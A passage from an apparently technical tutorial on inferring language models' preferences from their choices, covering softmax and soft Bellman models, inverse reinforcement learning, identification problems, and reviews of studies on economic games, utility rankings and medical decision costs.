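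The published formula also conflicts with the data. Qi and colleagues set all the coefficients for "other activities" to zero to fix the scale. In the formula as printed, this gives those activities zero weight and predicts that nobody spends any time on them, but respondents spent an average of 349 minutes. The estimates presumably come from a variant of the formula, such as one that takes the exponential of each weighted sum, but the paper doesn't give one. Until the variant is known, a coefficient's sign and relative size are easier to interpret than its exact value.

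Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the assumed utility function and may omit relevant characteristics. The survey also recorded what people did on a particular day, including what their jobs and families required, while the prompt asked the models to plan a typical day that would maximize happiness. The models tended to produce schedules in round numbers, with very little time for anything outside the three named activities. Some of the difference in weights may therefore come from comparing ideal days with actual ones.

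## Agents that plan ahead or face other players

Suppose an agent can take six dollars now, which ends the game, or take one dollar and go on to a second round, where it can take six dollars or two. The agent cares only about money and has a noise scale λ of two dollars. It will usually go on, because continuing is worth about seven dollars. But a researcher who fits the softmax rule to the immediate payoffs will find that the agent appears to prefer one dollar to six, and will estimate a negative precision.

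The softmax rule still works if the researcher applies it to *action values*. An action's value is its immediate utility plus the utility the agent expects from its later choices.

### The soft Bellman equation

Let u(s, a) be the immediate utility of action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this action leads to situation s′. The *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. The action value is

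Q(s, a) = u(s, a) + δ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of being in situation s′. If the agent will follow the softmax rule there too, that value is

V(s) = λ × log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

with the sum over the actions available in s. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the *soft Bellman equation*, which has V on both sides. The action probabilities are the usual softmax probabilities with Q in place of u.

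With δ = 1, the second round in the example is worth 2 × log(exp(6/2) + exp(2/2)) = 6.25 dollars. Going on is therefore worth 7.25 dollars and stopping is worth 6, so the agent goes on 65% of the time. The second round is worth more than 6 dollars because this agent values its random terms and expects to choose the option with the higher total.

The red-bus problem also affects earlier choices, because duplicate options in a later menu raise that menu's value. If the second round offered the six dollars as two differently worded options, its value would rise to 7.52 and the agent would go on 78% of the time.

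A researcher can avoid this by assuming that the agent plans as if it will always take the best action later. V is then the largest Q, the second round is worth six dollars, and the agent goes on 62% of the time. Under this assumption, the randomness in the agent's current choice is an error that it doesn't expect to make again.

### Estimating the parameters

The likelihood is calculated as before, except that the action values depend on the parameters, so the computer has to recalculate them at every step of the search:

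```
choose starting values for θ and λ
repeat:
    solve the soft Bellman equation for Q(s, a) in every situation
    turn the action values into probabilities with the softmax rule
    add up log P(a | s) over all observed actions
    change θ and λ so as to raise this total
until the total stops rising
```

In a game with a last round, the computer can solve the equation in one pass, working backwards from the end. In an open-ended problem, it can start from any guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this converges very slowly when δ is close to 1, and that the faster alternative takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of situations. For a language model, every different conversation is, strictly speaking, a different situation, so the researcher has to summarize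 each conversation in a few quantities, such as the money each player holds and the number of rounds left.

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

V(s) = Q(s, a) − λ × log P(a | s)

so observed frequencies can stand in for part of the calculation. In the example, the agent takes the six dollars in the second round 88% of the time, and 6 − 2 × log 0.88 is again about 6.25. Errors in the measured frequencies carry over to the estimates, but this matters less for AI agents than for people because a researcher can run an agent as often as the budget allows.

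### Two fields with the same likelihood

Economists call this model *dynamic discrete choice*. Rust developed it in 1987 by extending McFadden's random utility model to sequences of choices.

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same probabilities while trying to teach programs from demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function (their term for immediate utility) that explains what an expert did, so that a program can learn to pursue it. The maximum-entropy version, developed by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, totals attributes of the expert's behaviour, such as the miles of motorway on a driver's routes, and picks the most random way of behaving that matches the expert's average totals. The solution is the softmax rule applied to action values, and the weights θ are the multipliers that enforce the match.

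Maximum likelihood enforces the same match as for one-shot choices, but with later rounds discounted. Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic.

The fields differ mainly in how they use the estimates. Economists want to predict behavior under new rules, such as a different car tax, so they need the right utility function. Machine-learning researchers often need only one that produces good behavior. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a reward function to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes. Google Maps has since fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Nobody could interpret that many weights as a driver's preferences, but they improved the recommended routes.

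### Different utilities, same choices

Suppose the researcher in the two-round example estimates a separate utility for each of the four actions instead of assuming that the agent cares only about money. The choices can't determine these utilities, even if the researcher knows λ and δ. The utilities in each of the three columns below imply that the agent goes on 65% of the time and then takes the six dollars 88% of the time.

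| | Money only | Shifted | No future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: take six dollars and stop | 6 | 6 | −2.11 |
| Round 1: take one dollar and go on | 1 | −2 | −0.86 |
| Round 2: take six dollars | 6 | 9 | −0.25 |
| Round 2: take two dollars | 2 | 5 | −4.25 |
| Goes on if round 2 takes place only half the time | 28% | 16% | 65% |

The shifted agent's immediate utility for going on is three dollars lower than the first agent's, but its utility for each second-round option is three dollars higher, so the two agents have the same action values in the first round. The utilities in the last column are λ times the logarithms of the action probabilities. With these utilities, the second round is worth exactly zero, so a model of an agent that never looks ahead would fit the choices just as well.

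In general, the researcher can choose any number c(s) for each situation and replace the utilities with

u′(s, a) = u(s, a) + c(s) − δ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × c(s′)

without changing any action probability. Van der Laan and colleagues note that the converse also holds, so every utility function that fits the same probabilities has this form. An AI agent that runs tests before submitting its code may value running tests, or only the working code that they lead to. As long as the rules stay the same, its choices cannot show which.

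The last row of the table shows that the three agents behave very differently if the second round takes place only half the time. The ambiguity is therefore harmless only for questions about the original rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the utility functions that fit give the same difference in value between any two strategies if the rules and δ stay the same. In the example, going on and then taking six dollars is worth one dollar more than stopping at once in every column.

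To choose among the columns, the researcher needs a further restriction. A utility function with only a few parameters often provides one. If utility must be a fixed multiple of dollars received, only the first column is possible. The researcher can also fix the utility of one action in every situation. A study of people reading serialized fiction, for example, set the utility of quitting to zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to fixing an average of utility across actions, which helps when no single action has an obvious utility. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the choices perfectly.

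The researcher can also change the rules and watch the agent again, which is often impossible with people but easy with AI agents. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences determines its rewards up to a constant. Here, a few hundred runs with an uncertain second round would rule out at least two of the columns.

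If no restriction is credible, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, advise keeping every reward function that fits and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. They object that most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as true.

### Why an agent cooperates

In a game, the consequences of an action also depend on what the other player does, and the agent has to form a belief about that. Suppose an agent can keep four dollars or send them to a partner, who then receives twelve dollars and may return eight. The agent's utility is its own payoff plus a times the partner's, and it believes that the partner will return the money with probability p. The utility advantage of sending is then

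8p − 4 + a × (12 − 8p)

A selfish agent (a = 0) that expects a return with probability 0.75 has an advantage of 2 and, at λ = 2, sends the money 73% of the time. An altruistic agent with a = 0.4 that expects a return with probability 0.25 has the same advantage and sends the money equally often. If partners actually return the money a quarter of the time, the selfish agent is cooperating because of a mistaken belief.

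The researcher can separate these explanations by telling the agent how the partner will behave. If told that the partner is certain to keep everything, the selfish agent sends the money 12% of the time and the altruist sends it 60% of the time.

### Quantal response equilibrium

When the researcher can't control the partner's behavior, they can fill in the unknown beliefs by assuming a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player follows the softmax rule and each player's beliefs about the others match their actual choice probabilities.

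For example, two agents with λ = 2 notice the same fault in a shared system. Reporting it costs an agent four dollars, and if at least one of them reports it, both gain six. An agent that reports ends up with two dollars for certain, and one that stays silent expects 6p, where p is the probability that the other reports. By the softmax rule, each reports with probability

1/(1 + exp(3p − 1))

If each agent expected the other to report half the time, both would report 38% of the time, so both beliefs would be wrong. If they expected 38%, they would report 47% of the time. Repeating this calculation leads to 43%, where each agent's belief matches the other's behavior.

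To estimate preferences this way, the computer solves for the consistent probabilities at every trial value of θ and λ, much as it solves the soft Bellman equation. Some games have several equilibria, so the researcher may need to decide which one the players are in. With enough data on both players, it is simpler to use the partner's observed action frequencies as the agent's belief about what the partner will do.

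Either way, the researcher assumes that the agent predicts its partner correctly, which is doubtful for language models. In the prisoner's dilemmas of the previous section, GPT-4o's guess about how often others would reciprocate cooperation was far from both the human rate and its own rate.

### Fitting preferences and planning together

In an October 2026 study, Abels and colleagues avoid the problem of beliefs by giving the language model a scripted partner and telling it the script. They then jointly estimate how the model values outcomes and how well it plans.

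Their utility function is

U = [m × ((1 − a) × own + a × partner) − q × |own − partner| + e × environment] / 10

where "own" and "partner" are the two players' total earnings in tokens and "environment" is a separate score that pays nobody. The altruism share a runs from 0 to 1 and divides the material weight m between the two players. A positive inequality weight q means that the agent dislikes a gap in earnings, whoever is ahead, and a negative one means that it likes the gap. The environmental weight e cannot be negative. To fix the scale, Abels and colleagues require m + |q| + e = 1. Choices therefore determine only a and the ratios of the other weights. An agent with e twice as large as m, for instance, would give up two tokens of material payoff for one environmental unit.

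Besides the noise scale λ, the model has four parameters for imperfect decisions:

- the discount factor δ
- the probability ω that the agent considers only the current round
- a bonus b for repeating its previous action, which is negative if the agent tends to switch
- the probability ε of a lapse, in which it picks an action at random

The combined probability of an action is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a) + ω × P_one(a)] + ε/11

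P_full is the softmax probability based on action values for all remaining rounds, and P_one is the softmax probability based on action values for the current round only. In both, b is added to the log-odds of the previous action. The last term contains 11 because the agent can contribute any whole number of tokens from 0 to 10. Suppose a contribution of four tokens has a probability of 0.3 under full planning and 0.1 under one-round planning. With ω = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, its overall probability is about 0.24.

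The action values for full planning are calculated as if the agent will take the best action in every later round, so they do not follow the soft Bellman equation. In the two-round example, Abels and colleagues' method would predict that a fully planning agent continues 62% of the time instead of 65%.

They also multiply the same kind of likelihood by a prior distribution, instead of maximizing it, and draw many sets of parameter values from the result, the *posterior*. Sets that fit the choices better appear more often among the draws. The estimate for each parameter is the median of its draws. The advantage is that the draws show which parameters can compensate for each other. If a low altruism share and short planning explain the choices equally well, both will appear among the draws.

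### Three games and 24 personas

In all three games, each player receives ten tokens per round, for one to five rounds:

- **Public goods game:** Each token a player contributes returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to that player and an amount in the same range to the partner. Contributing always costs the contributor something.
- **Collective-risk game:** If the joint contribution falls short of a threshold, the players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept that round.
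- **Common-pool game:** The players extract from a shared stock. Heavy extraction lowers the return for both players and can make the stock collapse for good.

In the collective-risk game, an agent can cooperate for selfish reasons. Suppose the agent has ten tokens, the threshold is ten, its partner contributes five, and a shortfall destroys everything with probability 0.7. Contributing nothing leaves the agent with three tokens on average, while contributing the missing five leaves it with five for certain. If the probability is 0.3 instead, contributing nothing leaves it with seven on average, so an agent that still contributes probably cares about the partner or the environment.

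Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds, the payoffs, the initial inequality and the partner's script. Some partners always do the same thing, some copy the agent's previous action, and some punish selfish play for one round. For every persona, each language model played 100 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once.

Each persona was a plain-language instruction, such as to care only about one's own material outcome or to balance equality with the environment. Of the 24 personas, 23 had target values for the weights and one was an instruction to care about nothing. A control condition had no persona. The language models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all fairly small models with public weights, run at a temperature of 0.6.

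### Did the estimates recover the personas?

The correlation between target and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 one-shot tests, mostly standard questionnaires in which people divide money or donate it to a cause. The correlation on these tests was 0.83. The table gives the average estimates.

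| Parameter | Target | Games | One-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism share a | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share a | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality weight q | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality weight q | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality weight q | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Material weight m | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Material weight m | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material weight m | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
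| Material weight m | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environmental weight e | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environmental weight e | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The high correlations come largely from the extreme weights. In the games, material weights of one third and one half produced almost the same estimate on average. This isn't necessarily a failure of the language models or the estimator, because the personas' priorities were stated in words, and an instruction to care "strongly" about two things doesn't specify a weight of exactly one half for each.

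Personas told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. This may be because restraint in the common-pool game often raises the agent's own earnings as well as protecting the stock, which makes it harder to infer from the agent's choices which of the two it values.

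### Predicting new scenarios and new games

Abels and colleagues fitted the model to three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. It predicted significantly better than a model that kept the personas' target weights and fitted only the planning and noise parameters. This was true in every game and on every measure, including likelihood and the share of choices predicted correctly. The differences between the fitted and target weights therefore reflect real regularities in the choices and not just estimation error.

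They also used the parameters fitted to each game to predict actions in the other two, without refitting. In most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game, the transferred model predicted the chosen action more often than a perfect planner with the persona's target weights did. It did slightly worse than the planner for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse in the transfer from the common-pool game to the public goods game. For all three language models, parameters fitted to the collective-risk game best predicted actions in the other two, perhaps because that game shares features with both.

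The transferred model always had the higher likelihood too, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark gives almost no probability to any action except the best one, so a few deviations greatly lower its likelihood. The transferred model also kept the planning and noise parameters along with the preferences. Some of its success could come from a stable tendency to make errors or repeat actions, which would help prediction even if the preferences had changed.

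The one-shot tests predicted play in the games poorly. Without a persona, all three language models weighted their own and the other person's payoff about equally in the tests, but in every game the estimated altruism share was close to zero. Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict choices in the final round, where there is nothing left to plan. In every game, each language model earned more for itself than these predictions implied, so poor planning alone can't explain the difference between the tests and the games.

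Environmental weights were also much lower in the games, but that comparison is less convincing than the one for the altruism share. The environmental payoff was money for a cause in the tests and an abstract score in the games, while the other person's payoff was measured in tokens in both.

### Do the extra parameters clarify preferences or absorb them?

Suppose the agent in the two-round example goes on in 45% of runs instead of 65%. It may discount the second round by a factor of 0.74, consider only the current round in 35% of runs, or plan perfectly but dislike going on as much as losing $1.66. All three explanations predict the same choices in both rounds, so adding δ and ω to the model doesn't reveal the cause. A researcher who leaves out both parameters will attribute the whole difference to preferences.

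Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate an agent's preferences from how it makes decisions, so the prior matters. Their prior favors patient agents that plan fully and seldom lapse, but treats all combinations of preference weights as equally plausible. When either preferences or decision-making could explain the agent's choices, their estimates will therefore tend to attribute unusual behavior to preferences.

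Their design helps separate preferences from planning. In the final round, δ and ω have no effect, but every term of the utility function still does. The final rounds can therefore determine the preference weights, and the earlier rounds can then show how far ahead the agent looks. As a check, one can estimate the weights from final rounds alone. If they differ much from the estimates for all rounds, the planning parameters are probably picking up effects of preferences, or the preference weights are picking up effects of planning.

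The lapse rate is useful because it keeps a few careless answers from raising λ. With ε = 0.05, every action has a probability of at least 0.45%, so λ can describe the ordinary choices. The repetition bonus b is riskier. When the best action is the same in every round, an agent with strong preferences will repeat itself, and the fit may attribute that repetition to b instead of to the agent's preferences.

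The published comparisons don't show whether these additions are worthwhile. Abels and colleagues found that preferences predicted worse when they were fitted under the assumption of perfect planning and almost no noise, but any model with a reasonable λ would probably predict better than that. A comparison with a model that fits the preferences and λ but leaves out discounting, short planning, repetition and lapses would be more informative. If the larger model predicted no better, the simpler one would be preferable, since it allows fewer ways to explain a preference as a mistake.

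## Testing whether the estimated utility describes the agent

Maximum likelihood estimation will produce a guilt weight for almost any set of choices, including those of an agent that ignores the payoffs. Recovering known weights from simulated choices doesn't show whether the model describes the real agent. To test that, a researcher can compare predicted with observed choice frequencies, predict choices from new menus, and compare the model with simpler ones. Harder tests require collecting new data by rewording the task, changing it, and asking the agent about its priorities.

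### Choice frequency against fitted utility

A plot with one point per two-option menu reveals many problems. The horizontal axis is the fitted utility gap divided by λ, and the vertical axis is how often the agent chose the first option. If the model is right, the points follow an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. With 100 runs per menu, sampling error alone should move a point near the middle of the curve by less than 10 percentage points in 95% of cases.

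Different faults produce different patterns. If the points level off at 85% no matter how large the gap is, the agent sometimes answers at random and the model needs a lapse rate. If small-stakes menus follow a steep curve and large-stakes menus a shallow one, λ changes with the stakes. If menus with a round number in the first option all lie above the curve, the utility function probably lacks a term for round numbers. If utility has little effect on the choices, the fitted λ will be large, and the points will form a column near zero with frequencies scattered from low to high.

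To summarize the misses in one number, the researcher squares each miss, divides the square by the sampling variance p(1−p)/n and adds up the results. If the model is correct, the total for 20 menus and two fitted parameters should be about 18, and it would exceed 29 less than 5% of the time. With thousands of runs per menu, almost any model fails this test, even if its misses are small, so the average miss in percentage points is also worth reporting. The plot doesn't test the model if every action has its own free utility, because the points then lie on the curve by construction.

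### Menus left out of the fit

The researcher can then fit the model without some of the menus and predict the agent's choices on them. Leaving out individual runs isn't enough, because other runs of the same menus stay in the fit. Leaving out whole menus is better, and leaving out a whole kind of menu is better still. For example, guilt and altruism can be told apart only on menus where the agent is behind, so leaving out a random selection of other menus will never show that the researcher picked the wrong one.

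The average log-likelihood per choice is a good score if the researcher also calculates the worst and best scores one could reasonably expect. On a menu of two options, predicting 50% for each option scores −0.693. Suppose the agent takes one option in 80% of runs on a menu left out of the fitting. A prediction of exactly 80% would score −0.500, and a prediction of 70% would score −0.526. The 70% prediction achieves 87% of the possible improvement over the 50% prediction. If this percentage is high on the fitted menus and near zero or negative on the left-out ones, the parameters describe the agent's choices on the fitted menus and little else.

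### Fixed rules and predictors without utility

A fitted model can easily predict better than a coin toss, so it should also be compared with stronger baselines, such as a fixed rule with an error rate. If an agent splits equally in 95% of runs on every menu, the rule "split equally, with 5% errors" has one parameter and predicts as well as a utility function with three. There is then no reason to trust the fitted guilt weight on a menu where an equal split would cost the agent much more. GPT-4o almost always cooperated in the economic games, which is close to this case.

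The other competitor is a flexible statistical model, such as a collection of decision trees, that predicts choices from the payoffs, the order of the options and the wording, without assuming a utility function. If it predicts menus left out of the fit much better than the utility function does, the agent's choices contain regularities that the function misses. If it does no better, the function has captured about as much with far fewer parameters. The comparison is most informative on menus unlike those used in the fit, where the flexible model has little relevant data but a correct utility function should still predict well.

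### Rewording the task

If the parameters describe the agent, they should stay about the same when the researcher rewords the task and estimates them again. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion passed this test for some models and failed it badly for others. In January 2026, Cook and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford, published a study of how wording affects generosity in ten open-weight models.

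In the main game, one player offers another a share of a pot. They divide the pot that way if the second player accepts, but the first keeps everything if the second refuses, so a selfish player offers nothing. As a check, most of the models also played a version in which the second player chooses which share to take. An equal split is then both fair and the safest choice for a selfish player, and the offers clustered around half.

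The table gives average offers in the main game, calculated from the published regression coefficients. The models either advised the first player, took part directly, or read about "Player A" and then took on that role.

| Language model | Advises the player | Takes part directly | Plays "Player A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
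| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the description changed some models' offers a lot. Mistral Small 3.2 advised Player A to offer 6% but offered 51% when it played that role itself.

Cook and colleagues fitted one Fehr–Schmidt function per model by maximum likelihood, measuring money as a share of the pot. They publish the logarithms of the weights and swap the usual letters, so α is guilt and β is envy. Converted back from logarithms, the guilt weights are between 1.5 and 3.7 and the envy weights between 1.1 and 2.3 for every model except Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3. They cite averages of 0.42 and 0.49 for people, and conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people do. Maverick has a guilt weight of 0.17. Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never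 varied.

These weights support only part of that conclusion, because the game has the identification problem of the ten-dollar divisions. With a fixed pot, a player's share is one half, plus half its lead or minus half its shortfall. In the usual letters, the utility function therefore reduces to

½ − (β − ½) × lead − (α + ½) × shortfall

The offers determine only (β − ½)/λ and (α + ½)/λ, so they can't fix the guilt weight β, the envy weight α and λ separately. Phi 4's published values convert to a guilt weight of 1.48, an envy weight of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31, but a guilt weight of 0.81, an envy weight of 0.24 and a λ of 0.10 predict exactly the same offers. A model that mostly offers half must have a guilt weight above one half, which is higher than both human averages, but its envy weight could easily be lower than people's.

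The published standard errors are small for most of the models, so they don't reveal this problem. They can be small if every search starts from the same values and stops at about the same point on a flat ridge. Simulating agents with different values of λ would have exposed the problem, and adding menus with different totals would solve it. Cook and colleagues also treat the low fitted λ as a sign that inequality aversion explains the offers well, but λ is one of the values the data don't determine. They acknowledge that this utility function can account for practically any behavior in the game.

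### Hiding the social context and steering the model

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer a position to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full price. The trader's payoffs have the same structure as the first player's in the original game, and the most profitable discount is zero.

Offers generally moved towards zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and the idea of dividing a pot became more abstract. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. Giving the models personas had much less effect. A set of 60 personas accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% in any other model's.

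The researchers also changed the models' internal activations directly. They wrote pairs of currency prompts that differed in only a few words, for instance calling the model either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable", and computed the difference in activations between the two, called a *control vector*. Adding this vector while a model played the original game moved offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to make egalitarian offers.

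The study reports how offers changed in the disguised and steered games, but it doesn't report refitted weights. Refitting would have given lower guilt weights wherever offers fell, but lower weights alone wouldn't show that the models' preferences had changed.

One possibility is that the utility function is missing a variable for who the other player is. That player is a person in the original game and a financial institution in the currency version, and humans also share less with people who are socially distant from them. If guilt depended on who the other player is, the function could fit both versions with the same parameters. A researcher could test this by varying the player and the vocabulary separately, making the second player a bank in the original game and the buyer a named individual in the currency version. If offers depend on the player regardless of the vocabulary, the function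 needs that variable.

Another possibility is that the model understands the task differently. It may not notice that a discount is a gift to the buyer, or it may take the question for a textbook exercise with a correct answer. In the original game, models often cited research on such games when explaining their offers, and their reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by drawing their attention away from that research. The researcher can ask the model what each side would receive, or state both payoffs in every version. If the offers then converge, the original difference came from how the model understood the task.

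A change in preferences is the most plausible explanation when the task stays the same and the agent changes, as with control vectors. Even then, the vector might only make the model more likely to write small numbers. Asking the model how much it would keep, instead of how much it would offer, would distinguish these explanations, because a more selfish model should then give a larger number.

### Trying a different task

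Parameters that stay stable under rewording may still apply to only one kind of decision. Abels and colleagues tested this by applying preferences fitted in one game to another. Cook and colleagues instead tried to estimate a different preference, patience, in a more complex task.

In this task, an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and one job offer per day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day from then on, and the worker has a small chance of dying each day. A patient worker waits for a higher wage, so the lowest wage the model accepts implies a discount factor. Before calculating the discount factor, Cook and colleagues checked whether the model rejected wages below some threshold and accepted those above it, allowing for occasional errors. The larger models usually did, but the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer.

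Average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.8 per day, a dollar ten days from now is worth about 11 cents today. That is implausibly impatient for an agent instructed to maximize lifetime income. The estimates also varied widely for the same model and wording, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3. Describing the task as a job search instead of the sale of a financial asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's estimate by 0.46 and lowered Phi 4's by 0.38. Gemma 3's estimate fell by 0.26 when the benefit was higher than the average wage.

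A true discount factor shouldn't depend on the size of the benefit. The models were more likely bad at working out the value of waiting, and their errors appeared as impatience in the estimates.

### A separate utility for every outcome

Some studies estimate preferences over outcomes that have no common attributes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. A formula with a few weights could not cover such a list, so they estimated a separate utility for each outcome.

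They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes, asked which they would prefer, and swapped the order to allow for position bias. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it does so 69% of the time. The softmax rule has one λ for all options, whereas here each outcome can have its own amount of noise.

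The 500 outcomes require 1,000 parameters, two of which only fix the level and scale. The researcher doesn't have to assume which features of an outcome matter, but the fitted model can't predict anything about a 501st outcome. A Fehr–Schmidt function, by contrast, covers any division of money with two weights and λ.

The held-out test here uses new pairs of outcomes that each appear in other pairs in the fitting data. Predicting these choices correctly shows that they fit a consistent ranking, but does not show why one outcome ranks above another. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models had more consistent rankings. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. They concluded that language models develop value systems that could guide their actions.

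### Do preferred rewards improve a model's work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether such rankings affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences. They fitted the Thurstonian model to seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in four domains. Three domains covered saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species, and the fourth covered political policies. Across the 28 fits, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

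The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each task, a model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which text in each pair was better without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman compared 8,400 pairs and tried other changes to the prompt.

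| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text | 95% interval | Clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | |

The last column counts combinations of model and task. The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and the interval rules out an average advantage of more than about four percentage points. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either. Urging the models to do well gave an advantage of nearly 27 points, so the models could improve and the judges could detect the improvement. In a further test on essays, the preferred outcomes also made no detectable difference when the models could reason before writing.

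Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way shouldn't count as evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. The evidence for this is good, at least for these models and tasks, but the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A person who thinks a prize is fictional won't work harder for it, however much they would like it. The models' response to the harmful outcomes shows that they didn't ignore the promises altogether, but training to avoid harmful requests could explain that response even if they thought the sponsor was fictional. The models may also not hold back effort in ordinary writing, in which case a reward would change nothing unless the prompt asked for more.

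The result means that an estimated ranking can pass a held-out test on one kind of question and still predict nothing about another kind of behavior. To predict effort, we would need to know at least how much effort lowers the agent's utility and how the agent believes effort affects the chance of winning, and the choices between outcomes contain no information about either.

### Fitted costs and stated costs

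A researcher can also ask the agent what its priorities are and compare the answer with the estimates. Yamin and colleagues did this in May 2026 with four models and four medical conditions: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. For each patient, a model gave the probability of illness in one conversation and, in another, chose whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer.

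The utility function is the negative of an expected loss, with separate losses for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 5 and 0.5, respectively. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 5p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. Expected loss is lowest if the agent rules out illness when p is below 10%, diagnoses it when p is above 50% and defers in between.

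Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs with the softmax rule. They then asked the models to state their costs, in general and for specific patients. The table shows how often each model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given the model's stated probability and each set of costs. For the last column, the decision prompt also included the probability the model had given earlier.

| Language model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, specific patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, probability in prompt |
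|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs usually describe the decisions much worse than the fitted costs do. All four models exaggerated the cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm. Llama's stated costs for specific patients, however, do almost as well as its fitted costs. The score appears to use the same decisions the researchers used to estimate the fitted costs, which would favor those costs, but with so few parameters this advantage should be small.

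A fixed rule would be a useful comparison. When the prompt gave no probability, some models deferred almost every time, so the rule "always defer" would also score high for them. Those deferrals may not reflect a low cost of deferring. The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision and didn't mention a cost. A "no" counted as a deferral, but it may have meant only that the model was unsure.

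The percentages in the last column are close to 100, but the cost function amounts to two cutoffs on the probability, so a model that follows fixed cutoffs without weighing any costs would have the same score. To test whether the model weighs costs, the researcher has to change them and see whether the cutoffs move as predicted.

Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use and predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it fully adopted them. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the fitted costs had some predictive value outside the original prompt. The correlation was 0.91 when they refitted the costs to the new decisions, which suggests that much of the error came from models adopting the instructed costs imperfectly. However, the second figure is not a forecast, because it uses the decisions it is supposed to predict.

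Giving the models the true probability of illness should have improved decisions most where their own probabilities were worst, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. Refitting showed that the models acted as if deferring had lower utility than before. The prompt was meant to correct a belief, but it also changed the models' apparent preferences, or perhaps only made them more willing to say that they could decide.

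### Do language models have beliefs?

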